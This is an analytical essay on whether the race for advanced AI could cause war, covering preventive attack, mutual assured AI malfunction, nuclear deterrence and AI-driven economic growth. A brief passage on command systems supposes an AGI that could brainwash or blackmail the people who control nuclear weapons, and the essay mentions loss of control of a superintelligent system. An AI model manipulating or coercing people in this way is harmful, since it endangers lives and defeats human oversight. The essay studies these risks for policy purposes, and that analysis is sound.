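If AI gives steadily greater benefits as a state puts more resources into it, the lagging state is better off waiting, because attacking would hurt it more than falling a little further behind. If AI instead gives a sudden, decisive advantage past some threshold, waiting could leave the lagging state worse off than war would. In both cases the leader wants to keep its lead, since AI is useful even to a country with no enemies.

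Pruet and colleagues add a case between these two, in which AI becomes extraordinarily good at a few things, such as hacking, but stays ordinary at others. Such an uneven advantage matters for war only if the strong area is decisive by itself or the leading state can use it before its rival catches up. They note that AI's abilities in mathematics, coding and writing have tended to improve together so far, so the first state to reach one threshold may be the first to reach several.

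They also explain how small improvements could produce a sudden military advantage. A planner that looks ten moves ahead can set a trap that closes on the ninth move, and an opponent that sees only eight moves ahead will walk into it. Improving from six moves to seven would not help the opponent avoid this trap, because it would need to see nine moves ahead. Similarly, a decision about supplies can look good for weeks and then leave an army stranded. The example is theoretical, and real armies also contend with bad weather and missing information, but it shows that steady improvement in AI capabilities need not produce a steady change in military power.

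The same distinction matters for negotiations over AI itself. A government that lets a rival buy advanced chips strengthens that rival for the next round of bargaining. In a model of Fearon's that Powell discusses, states can make a long series of such concessions without fighting, provided that each one changes the balance of power only a little. Powell shows that bargaining can break down if a single concession shifts the balance far enough. By this reasoning, selling a rival somewhat better chips every year would be safer than a single sale that took it past a decisive threshold, though nobody knows where such a threshold might be.

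The most doubtful assumption is that one side is permanently behind. Chinese models trail American ones by several months on most measures, and a state that expects to catch up loses much less by waiting. A seven-month lead could justify a war only if the leading state could use it to do something irreversible in that time. Present evidence is closer to the gradual case. The largest measured speed-up in AI research is roughly a doubling at one company, and it applies to building models, which armies and economies have yet to absorb.

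### Who would attack whom?

The most direct study of the question is RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). It starts from the claim that AGI would transform the balance of power and examines how this would affect the politics of war. After working through three scenarios, it concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to launch a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

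The second finding follows from the model above, though it may seem surprising because the weaker state has more to fear. A state with a monopoly would be the declining state if its rival was about to catch up. It would probably win a war today, so its rival can offer it little more in return for not fighting. With δ = 0.9 and no cost of war, a state with a 90% chance of winning would fight to prevent that chance from falling by just over one percentage point a year, while a state with a 20% chance would accept a fall of almost nine points.

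The leading state shares responsibility for avoiding war, because it might attack to keep its lead. Most discussion in Washington concerns what China might do to stop the United States, which currently leads. But the American analyst Jacob Stokes has argued that the US government should consider military strikes on Chinese data centres if China were close to reaching AGI first. Data centres are already targets in ordinary wars. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

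*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations to the period before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. It finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mostly because of commitment problems. This would be hard to dispute if superintelligence gave its owner permanent control over everyone else and both governments knew it was coming, because the loser could not rely on any promise from the winner. Burdette and Demelash's RAND estimate that war is unlikely is more plausible today, when governments disagree about whether such superintelligence is possible and war between nuclear powers would be ruinous.

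The race to build AGI could also lead to sabotage. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND paper, Root (2026) analysed the race between the United States and China as a mathematical game. When the two states choose only once, they sabotage each other, because sabotage is the better choice for each whatever the other does. This happens even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Root found that cooperation could become possible in a version where risks such as misuse or loss of control build up over time, because both states then have a reason to limit the spread of AGI. Sabotage could be likely even if war is unlikely, and it could itself start a crisis.

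### What leaders believe

Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues starts from the premise that governments act on what they expect AI to do. For the AI race to cause war, he writes, it would first have to give leaders a reason to attack, such as fear or overconfidence. They would then have to decide that attacking was worth the risk. At both steps, their beliefs about AGI matter more than how fast it is approaching.

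The revised RAND study put the risk of preventive attack highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and great military power, and that whoever gets it first will stay ahead. The newsletter Import AI, which quoted this finding, argued that an adviser who persuades a president that AI will change the world may also be making the case for an attack. Keeping leaders uninformed is not much safer, since they might then learn about a rival's progress suddenly, during a crisis.

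Uncertainty about what AGI will be like could make war more or less likely. According to the reposted abstract of RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, it might make the pressure to act especially strong, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger they cannot see clearly. The American decision about China in 1964 shows how a modest estimate of the threat can favour restraint, and the invasion of Iraq shows the opposite. The outcome probably depends on how difficult an attack looks, because leaders who expect an attack to be easy will need less evidence to order one.

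False hopes of an easy victory are dangerous. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* warns that aggressors often have a theory of how they will win quickly, often based on new technology. In 1914 Germany's railways and industry encouraged its leaders to think they could defeat France quickly and then turn on Russia. Hitler was so confident after his rapid defeat of France that he sent troops deep into the Soviet Union without winter coats. In 2003 the American government hoped that precision weapons would make Iraq a "cakewalk". The weapons helped to overthrow Saddam Hussein quickly, but a long war followed. Vladimir Putin may have expected the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 to go almost as smoothly as his seizure of Crimea.

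AI could encourage the same mistake, because it speeds up attacks and might seem able to eliminate an enemy's leaders or command systems in the first hours. In the model, overconfidence raises a leader's estimate of p, the chance of winning now. A leader can be too optimistic about a war now and too pessimistic about the future, and both errors favour attack.

The Brookings argument draws mostly on wars that went badly, which weakens it. Brookings accepts that some quick victories happen, and a list of disasters cannot show how often leaders had high hopes for a new weapon but kept the peace. These wars are still good evidence that winning the first battles does not settle a war. Leaders should be particularly suspicious of AI weapons tested only in simulations, since a real enemy will not behave like the simulated one.

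### Keeping the peace by threatening sabotage

The best-known proposal for managing these dangers is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect that no great power would let a rival reach superintelligence alone. A rival that succeeded could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control of the system might harm everyone. States would therefore sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, and since every state could expect this, none would try. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

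The sabotage could start with spying and secret interference in a model's training. If that failed, a state could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power supply or cooling, and eventually bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues think states already have the means and the motive for much of this. In their paper, they both predict how states will behave and advise on how to keep the result stable.

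They prefer this to three alternatives. Leaving AI unrestricted would let terrorists and criminals misuse it. A voluntary halt would depend on every great power keeping its word. A single government project to build superintelligence first would frighten rivals into the attack it was meant to make impossible. This last criticism is persuasive because a state on its way to permanent dominance cannot credibly promise to be kind afterwards, which is the commitment problem again.

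Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded for RAND within days in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written later by one of the three, summarises their objections. First, they argue that the threat is not believable. Each country has hundreds of sites that matter to AI, and neither the United States nor China could destroy all of those in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Neither has intelligence about the other's progress that is reliable enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.

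Hendrycks and colleagues answer the first objection by arguing that a saboteur need only spoil the most important project, not destroy every data centre. A corrupted training run or a damaged power station might be enough. In about 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme without causing a war. But it only delayed the programme. An AI company keeps copies of its models and can move work to other machines, so a hidden attack might gain only a few months. Mueller observes that the attacks easiest to conceal are also likely to do the least damage. A state that feared permanent domination would want more than a delay, which would push it towards bombing.

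To detect hidden progress, the strategy relies on spies, weak security at AI companies and the size of data centres. It also calls for more openness, including AI-assisted inspections. Some of this is realistic, since large data centres are easy to see and company secrets do leak. But METR could not say precisely how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, even with access to the company's internal data. A spy with less access would struggle to tell a year of ordinary good progress from the start of a bid for dominance.

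The same problem affects red lines. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain in advance which actions would bring which response, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. But AI research has no equivalent of a nuclear test. Using AI to build better AI is the obvious candidate for a red line, but leading companies already do this to some extent, so a government would have to say how much is too much, in terms that its rival could check. Mueller adds that a precise red line encourages a rival to go right up to it, while a vaguer one might keep the rival further away.

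The strategy also proposes keeping data centres away from cities to limit escalation, since an attack on one would then kill fewer people. That would help if the attacked government saw the strike as a message about AI. But the government might see it as an attack on its homeland by a nuclear power, and AI companies' data centres may also be running systems for hospitals, banks and military logistics. The threat of attack could also speed up the AI race, because a state that thought it could finish before the attack came would have a reason to hurry and to hide its work.

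The strategy is convincing as a prediction that great powers will spy on and interfere with each other's AI projects, and Root's game supports that prediction, but it is much weaker as a way of keeping peace. Nuclear deterrence depends on everyone noticing an attack and nobody doubting that the punishment would be terrible. Sabotage of an AI project might go unnoticed, fail or start a larger war. Debs and Monteiro's work on secret arms programmes suggests that the strategy is most likely to succeed where states can see each other's projects clearly. Inspection and openness are therefore more important than the threat of sabotage.

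### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller describes three kinds of options for a state that fears a preventive attack: protecting itself, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring its rival. He wants governments to combine them.

Protection is deterrence by denial. A state can harden or hide its data centres, spread work across several countries, and make sure that no single failure can stop the whole programme. It has to pay for these measures in advance, and the expense of spare capacity and strict security may slow its own AI research. An attacker can also pick whichever weak point is left. Mueller counts striking the rival's weapons first as a form of denial, but between the United States and China such a strike could start the war it was supposed to prevent.

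Threatening retaliation takes few resources unless a rival attacks anyway and the threat has to be carried out. It best deters large attacks, because nuclear weapons make even a small chance of escalation frightening. For smaller attacks, the obvious threat is to do the same damage in return, but this may not deter a state that is losing the AI race, because it might gladly give up its own weaker programme to halt the leader's. The threatened punishment would therefore have to go beyond AI, and the rival may doubt that anyone would start a wider conflict over a sabotaged data centre.

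Reassurance makes holding back from an attack more attractive. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, which chose a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and thinks that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI might feel similarly. To reassure China, the United States could share some technology with it, open parts of its own work to inspection or develop AI jointly with other countries. However, governments are slow to change their opinion of a rival, and they trust its actions more than its words. Promises of future benefits also face the commitment problem that Fearon described. Mueller advises making benefits continuous and conditional on good behaviour, so that neither side has to trust a promise about the distant future.

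China may not want to attack. Mueller suggests that it might let American companies pay for the discoveries, copy them and try to make better use of them. Preventive strikes would then disrupt an arrangement that benefits China, so Beijing would put its effort into espionage. This strategy looks sensible because Chinese models lag only a short time behind American ones. It would become less attractive if American companies kept their best models secret for long periods, or if a lead began to grow by itself.

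The three approaches can conflict, so governments cannot get the full benefit of all of them at once. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to remain vulnerable so that no state can safely bid for dominance, whereas protection would make them harder to attack. Protecting its laboratories lowers a state's risk from a surprise attack, but gives its rivals more reason to fear what it might build there. Sharing technology reduces suspicion but also gives a rival better tools for attack.

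Some measures help without making anyone else less safe. Mueller recommends better ways of identifying who carried out a cyberattack, which would discourage secret sabotage and reduce the risk of retaliating against the wrong country. He also favours backup systems and spare capacity. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) develops this into a plan for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare for a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. In the model, a state that can recover from falling behind faces a smaller d, so it has less reason to attack while it still can. The plan does not require China's agreement, and China could adopt it too.

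## Could a lead in AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Much of the fear behind these plans is that whoever leads in AI could dominate everyone else. Dominating a nuclear-armed state would take more than a richer economy and a better army. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment think tank, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little power over Russia on issues that matter enough to Russia. He and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, had asked in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 whether AI could change this.

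A commentary from LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, argues that the winner of the AGI race will not "rule the world" if nuclear deterrence survives. It also argues that undermining deterrence would endanger everyone, including the winner, because other states would take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

### Fearon on the nuclear revolution

James Fearon, whose explanations of war appear above, expects nuclear deterrence to survive. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he uses "AGI" for everything from today's models to superintelligence, so that his argument does not depend on how far AI progresses.

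Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary mainly because they let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army, rather than because of the size of the explosions. Before 1945, a state's safety from invasion depended on its own forces and its allies, and in the long run on its economy. North Korea has 7% as many people as the United States and 2% as many as China, and its economy is tiny. Before nuclear weapons, it would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now it can deter an invasion by itself. Even an enormous AI-driven boom in the American economy would not make invading North Korea safe.

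North Korea is an imperfect example, because nobody invaded it between the end of the Korean War in 1953 and its first nuclear test in 2006 either. It already had China's support and could bombard Seoul with conventional weapons. But the case does show that a huge advantage in wealth and warheads has not enabled the United States to stop the nuclear programme.

Fearon compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the prize. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, or even by using a few nuclear weapons. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid. Kim Jong Un, for example, probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him. War is still possible,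 and the risk is greatest where both sides care intensely, as they may over Taiwan. A state with an AI lead could still win disputes over things that matter less to the weaker state.

### Finding every weapon at once

Fearon argues that to escape this situation, the leader would need either to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used or to stop nearly all of them from arriving. The first option, often called a "splendid first strike", requires near-perfect reliability. Suppose an attacker must destroy 100 submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores, and has a 99% chance of success against each. If the chances are independent, it will destroy all 100 only 37% of the time. With a 99.9% chance against each, it will destroy them all 90% of the time. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

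Nobody could know these percentages in advance. Engineers can improve an air-traffic system by watching it work every day, but in a first strike, thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work together for the first time, against an enemy trying to confuse them. Fearon doubts that AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success without realistic tests.

Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and distorts sound. They are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might find them by combining faint signals from sonar, from sensors that detect the magnetic effect of a steel hull, and from satellites that look for wakes. Launchers on trucks should be easier to find, since software can search satellite images far faster than people can. Finding them would shrink the area an attacker had to bombard. But Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence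 and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a launcher may have moved by the time a missile reaches it.

Many of the defender's countermeasures are cheap. The defender can hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks and play recordings of submarines underwater. A commander can choose a route by tossing a coin, and no AI would have the information to predict the result. Fearon also relays a suggestion that ballistic-missile submarines could hide in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where no enemy navy could follow them.

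States do not always respond in time. Winter-Levy cites research suggesting that the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well for parts of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The advantage was never large enough for a splendid first strike, but it lasted for years, so Fearon's confidence in countermeasures needs some qualification.

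### Geist on the limits of computers

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes a stronger claim in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). He argues that combining sensor data into a complete picture may be too hard for any computer. Lin (2025) explains two separate reasons why this might be so in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book.

First, some of the data will be wrong. A sensor may be faulty, or an enemy may have planted the evidence. An analyst needs a theory about which reports to ignore, and cannot get one from more reports of the same doubtful quality. Geist told NPR that a bigger computer cannot make up for missing knowledge (KBIA, *A new book asks if AI can cause the kinds of nuclear*, 2023).

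The second reason is computational complexity, meaning how fast the work grows as a problem gets bigger. Many arrangements of forces could produce the same sensor readings. If each of 100 vehicles might be a launcher or a decoy, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. More data can eliminate some of these, but the computer must check each new reading against all the others. Geist argues that the computing needed for a complete picture grows faster than anyone could supply it.

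Lin notes that this result applies to the worst case. Real situations may be easier, and a computer can often find a nearly correct answer with far less work. A nearly correct answer would be excellent for a general fighting a tank battle, where missing a few tanks is acceptable, but an attacker that missed one submarine could lose several cities. The defender will also try to bring about the worst case. In War on the Rocks in 2019, Geist imagined AI systems that plan deception, calling them "fog of war machines". A state could even add signs of fakery to its genuine radio traffic, so that its enemy could not learn what real traffic looks like.

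Winter-Levy leaves open whether very advanced AI could solve the problem. Geist's point about unreliable data is the more persuasive of the two because it would still apply if someone found a much faster way to do the calculations.

### Command systems and missile shields

An attacker could also try to stop the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks on command systems the most plausible way for AI to affect deterrence, and also the hardest to assess. Even a short delay might give the attacker time to hunt down the remaining launchers. However, testing malicious software on the real network would risk discovery, and a rival that found it might think a nuclear attack had begun.

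Fearon proposes isolating command systems from other networks and protecting messages with random codes on paper. Isolation can fail, as it did when the Stuxnet worm reached Iranian machines that had no internet connection. But states also prepare for the loss of their commanders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the captain to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. He adds that nuclear deterrence might not be among the five worst problems in such a world.

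A missile shield would have to track warheads travelling at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them within about half an hour. Decoys cost less than interceptors. Interceptors in orbit can hit a missile soon after launch, before it releases decoys, but only a few are in the right place at any moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 orbital interceptors to reliably stop one North Korean Hwasong-18.

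Even a perfect shield would cover only missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross an ocean. Fearon also asks why a state could not smuggle in small bombs, given how many drugs criminals smuggle in. Ukraine has hidden drones deep inside Russia and used them to attack airfields, although a nuclear weapon would be easier to detect and much more dangerous to lose.

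### The case for a decisive lead

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that many of these obstacles are financial. If AI did most of the design and engineering, the leading state could afford several huge projects at once. Radar satellites could look for submarine wakes, and laser satellites could find submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines. The radar satellites would also find mobile launchers, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space would shoot down any missiles that survived the first strike. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make a president more willing to attack.

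Combining a disarming strike with a missile defence matters more than either project alone. Fearon considers a disarming strike and a perfect defence separately, but an attacker with both would need neither to be perfect. Suppose a strike has a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 single-warhead missiles, and a defence has a 95% chance of stopping each survivor. The strike alone would have less than a 1% chance of destroying every missile, but together they would have a 78% chance of letting none through. The attacker would still face a 22% chance of losing at least one city, and these figures assume that failures are unrelated. Even so, Fearon's chapter does not fully answer this argument.

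Pimpale's cost estimates are less convincing. He expects AI to make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. At the two American rocket companies he uses as evidence, research and development takes 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales take another 21% to 22%. If AI did all of this work for free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. A tenfold fall would also require production costs to drop by around 70% to 80%. Some of that is possible, because production costs include engineers' work and overpriced components, but rockets would still need factories and fuel.

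A tenfold fall in the cost of interceptors might not be enough anyway. In Pimpale's example, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, so a tenfold fall would only make the prices equal. The $100,000 interceptor he imagines would require a hundredfold fall. Equal prices could still favour the United States against a much poorer rival, but China could compete. Pimpale also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same, but Chinese AI developers are only months behind, and their AI could make China's missiles cheaper too.

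*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly concludes that China could probably use its own AI to keep its deterrent safe. It is more pessimistic about Russia, which has a large arsenal but little AI, and about small nuclear powers. It argues that deterrence only gives these states more time. Nuclear weapons can protect a state from invasion, but they don't prevent its decline. The Soviet Union collapsed with its nuclear arsenal intact, partly because it could not keep up economically.

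Rivals would see most of Pimpale's projects coming. Even the Trump administration's optimistic estimate for building Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, was three years. But Winter-Levy warns that better analysis could suddenly let the United States learn far more from the images and signals it already collects, without its rivals knowing. A rival could deploy decoys fairly quickly, although *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. A hidden advance in analysis is therefore a more serious threat to deterrence than a giant shield.

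### Small gains and frightened leaders

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike would pay. Let V be the value of success, π the chance of success, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I the cost of the attack itself. Striking is worthwhile if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If D is 100 and I is 0, a leader with a 90% chance of success would attack only for a prize worth more than 11. At 99%, a prize just above 1 would be enough. Small improvements therefore matter a great deal when success is already likely. But a leader would have to tell 90% from 99%, which is very difficult because of the testing problem Fearon raises. The paper then argues that this restraint does not apply to the AGI race because the winner would dominate its rivals completely, an assumption that Fearon disputes.

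The formula treats failure as a single outcome, but a strike could partly fail. Winter-Levy describes a long disagreement over how much a partial success would matter. Most academic specialists think that if a tenth of Russia's weapons survived, the damage would be so terrible that the American advantage would mean little. The US government has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and has planned to limit the damage by destroying enemy weapons. Russia and China have to plan for the US government's view, whether or not it is right.

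Fearon accepts that AGI could make a first strike more likely to succeed. He doubts a leader would launch one in cold blood, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. A 2018 RAND report, quoted in Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), found that a system for tracking launchers "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". It added that a nearly effective system might be even more dangerous than one that already works.

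States that fear for their weapons can build more of them, move them faster or let junior officers launch them. These measures make retaliation more certain, but they are expensive and increase the risk of accidents. A government might also decide to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), this would force nuclear powers to take increasingly ambiguous warnings seriously. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned. Launching on warning would leave less time for such a judgement.

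Horowitz argues that states confident in their ability to retaliate are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways, such as automating parts of a nuclear response. An American advance that frightened Russia could therefore make a Russian launch by mistake more likely. He also sees reasons for hope, since military leaders want to keep control of their nuclear weapons, and AI that detected a launch sooner would give them more time to think. He acknowledges that there is no empirical evidence yet to settle the matter.

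AI could thus make nuclear relations considerably more volatile even if Fearon is right about the outcome. His argument is strongest as a reason for the leading state not to attempt a first strike, and it gives much less assurance about what a frightened rival might do in the meantime.

### States without nuclear weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons. About thirty more, including most of NATO, Japan and South Korea, rely on an American promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. The other 150 or so have neither, and a war between one of them and a great power would still be decided by which side is stronger. LawAI's argument that the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world therefore applies mainly to nuclear powers and their allies.

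Fearon expects AI to matter in ordinary wars. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold off Russia. He guesses that AI will favour defenders on the whole, because better surveillance and targeting are most dangerous to troops crossing open ground. Cyberattacks might also discourage aggression by making every complicated operation less reliable. But these effects depend on both sides having good AI. An attacker might win quickly if it alone could disable its enemy's communications and find its own security flaws. A poor state could face such an attacker even if AI favours defence in general.

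The security of American allies depends largely on whether the American promise to defend them is believable. A president who expected to lose two cities might be more willing to defend Seoul than one who expected to lose twenty, so better American targeting could reassure South Korea while alarming China. But AI cannot make a reluctant president keep the promise, and Zakaria observes in *The quiet collapse of global nuclear stability* that alliances already feel shakier.

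If AI makes the strongest armies much stronger, nuclear weapons become more valuable to other states. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* sets out the case for nuclear weapons as insurance and then disputes it. Ukraine has hit targets connected with Russia's nuclear forces, Iran has fired missiles at Israel, and India and Pakistan attacked far across each other's borders in May 2025. These attacks show that a nuclear arsenal does not stop missiles and raids. But Fearon thinks nuclear weapons prevent conquest, and none of the attackers was trying to conquer a nuclear power. A government that fears invasion would still have a strong reason to want them.

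Trying to get nuclear weapons would be dangerous for a state that lacks them. A nuclear programme takes years, and better AI surveillance might expose it early enough for a rival to launch a preventive attack. A new nuclear power would also start with a small arsenal, which is easier to destroy in a first strike or stop with a missile shield. AI may therefore increase the demand for nuclear weapons among the states least able to build a secure arsenal. This inequality would remain even if Fearon is right, and states' efforts to escape it would add to volatility.

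### The danger that worries Fearon more

Fearon thinks two of the five problems on Mitre and Predd's list, wonder weapons and systemic shifts, are too unlikely to justify an intense arms race or a pre-emptive attack. He is more worried that AGI will help individuals and small groups make weapons that can kill huge numbers of people. States have usually had reasons not to use biological weapons, including fear of retaliation and the difficulty of protecting their own people. If anyone could design and release a deadly, highly infectious disease, at least a few of the world's eight billion people would try.

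Making and spreading a biological weapon takes more than a design, and the work has often been too difficult for small groups. AI might also help develop vaccines. Fearon hopes the United States and China will cooperate to keep the means to make such weapons from spreading, as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear weapons. But the same biological research brings great medical benefits, so governments will find it much harder to restrict access or check for forbidden work.

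Fearon's other main concern is subversion, because individuals, groups and states could all use AI to make propaganda more effective. He expects people to become more divided and less willing to trust anyone, which social media has already encouraged, but he thinks it fanciful that AI could make a whole population believe whatever its owner wanted. He thinks international cooperation against subversion is even less likely than cooperation on disease. A distrustful society would also find it harder to deal with either problem.

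## How far ahead could one state pull?

Nuclear weapons can deter an invasion, but they cannot stop rivals from growing faster. If AI sped up growth in only one country, that country could end up with most of the world's wealth without attacking anyone.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If a state of that size grew 10% a year while everyone else grew 3%, it would produce half of world output in about 17 years. It would start with a third as much output as the rest of the world combined, and that ratio would have to triple, rising by a factor of 1.10/1.03 each year. At 30% growth, it would take about 5 years.

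| Leader's growth per year | Growth elsewhere | Years to half of world output | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 17 | 50 |
| 30% | 3% | 5 | 14 |
| 30% | 20% | 14 | 41 |

Other countries might also reach the leader's growth rate after a delay. If the leader grew 30% a year for seven months before everyone else reached that rate, its share of world output would rise from 25% to just under 28% and then stay there. With a three-year delay, its share would reach 40%. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, and a lead that long would not produce a dominant economy unless something extended it.

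### How a lead could feed itself

A lead grows fastest when AI improves AI software, as it already does to some extent at Anthropic. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes this from two slower feedback loops, one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots manufacture more of them. New software can run on existing chips within weeks, while a new chip factory takes years to build. Better software would mostly help whoever already has the best models and the most chips. The slower loops would also help countries that make chips or have many factories, such as Taiwan, South Korea and China.

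AI could also let a state expand its workforce by buying chips. Raising and educating an engineer takes more than twenty years, but a state with enough chips can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call AI chips the "currency of economic power" for this reason. They expect power to depend less on population and more on how capable a state's AI is and how many chips are available to run it.

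Profits could then pay for more chips and power stations. But money does not guarantee a good model. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that a frontier model costs billions of dollars to develop, and that only five companies have been able to spend that much. Three of them have had little success.

A lead in AI may also cover many fields at once, because models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together. A country that fell behind in shipbuilding could once move into making cars, but it would have fewer alternatives if one rival had AI that did the best engineering, programming and scientific research in every industry.

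### What would ten times the compute buy?

A simple formula gives a rough answer, at least for AI research itself, to the question Pruet and colleagues raised about a nation with ten times its adversary's compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

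With ten times the compute and the same researchers, progress would be about 2.8 times as fast (10^0.45). If AI did all the research, ten times the compute could also run ten times as many AI researchers, and progress would be ten times as fast. People still direct the work at the leading companies, so the speedup today would probably be closer to 2.8 times.

A state progressing 2.8 times as fast as its rival would gain almost two years on it every year if neither learned from the other. If the rival could copy every advance after seven months, it would stay seven months behind, but the gap in ability could still grow because each of those months would contain almost three times as much progress.

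The exponents are only estimates, but other evidence also suggests that compute matters a great deal in research. METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Tadepalli argues that the share is less than half after allowing for the extra research compute the company would have wanted as its researchers became more productive. OpenAI's progress also sped up in 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company credits this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation.

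A country with many chips may not be able to use them quickly in a crisis. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how fast a country can produce AI output of a given quality and how long it would take to redirect its chips to a national emergency. A country whose chips belong to many private companies could respond more slowly than a rival that has fewer chips but whose army already uses them. Pruet and colleagues also warn that a nation could weaken itself by spending too much on the wrong kind of AI.

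### Could an economy grow 30% a year?

Japan, South Korea and China each grew by close to 10% a year for long periods, largely by adopting technology that richer countries already had. A country at the frontier has nobody to copy, so to grow that fast it would need AI to provide a similar boost to growth.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a mathematical model of how AI could speed up economic growth. Investment pays for more compute and better algorithms, which allow AI to do more kinds of work. AI workers then raise output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI. In the model, the world economy grows at 2 to 20 times its usual rate of about 3% a year while automation is under way.

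Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, found that economic growth in the GATE model could pass 20% a year when AI could do only 30% of economically useful tasks. For growth to pass 30% a year, AI had to automate 50–70% of tasks. They then added three obstacles: AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much automation is possible, and workers whose tasks are automated cannot move to other tasks. Even with these obstacles, when AI could do 40% of tasks, growth was 12% a year, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak.

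How much automation helps depends on how badly the remaining human work holds everything else up. Suppose AI does a fraction f of tasks at almost no cost and people move to the rest. With the default value that GATE uses for how poorly one task substitutes for another, a simplified calculation multiplies the effective workforce by

1/(1 − f)^2.54.

Automating 30% of tasks multiplies the effective workforce by 2.5, and automating half multiplies it by almost 6. If people cannot move to other tasks, these figures fall to 1.7 and 2.9. The gain happens only once, so the growth rate depends on how quickly tasks are automated. If automating 30% of tasks took five years, the effective workforce would grow about 20% a year, but if it took twenty years, it would grow less than 5% a year. Output would grow more slowly, because workers also need machines and buildings. Very fast growth therefore requires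 fast adoption as well as capable AI, and it lasts only while automation continues.

GATE leaves out many obstacles to adoption. It assumes that AI can eventually do any task given enough compute and innovation, and that software can replace people without robots. But it also leaves out progress in other technologies, which would raise growth. With its default settings, GATE projected 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Its recommended investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, fifty times the size of OpenAI's Stargate project.

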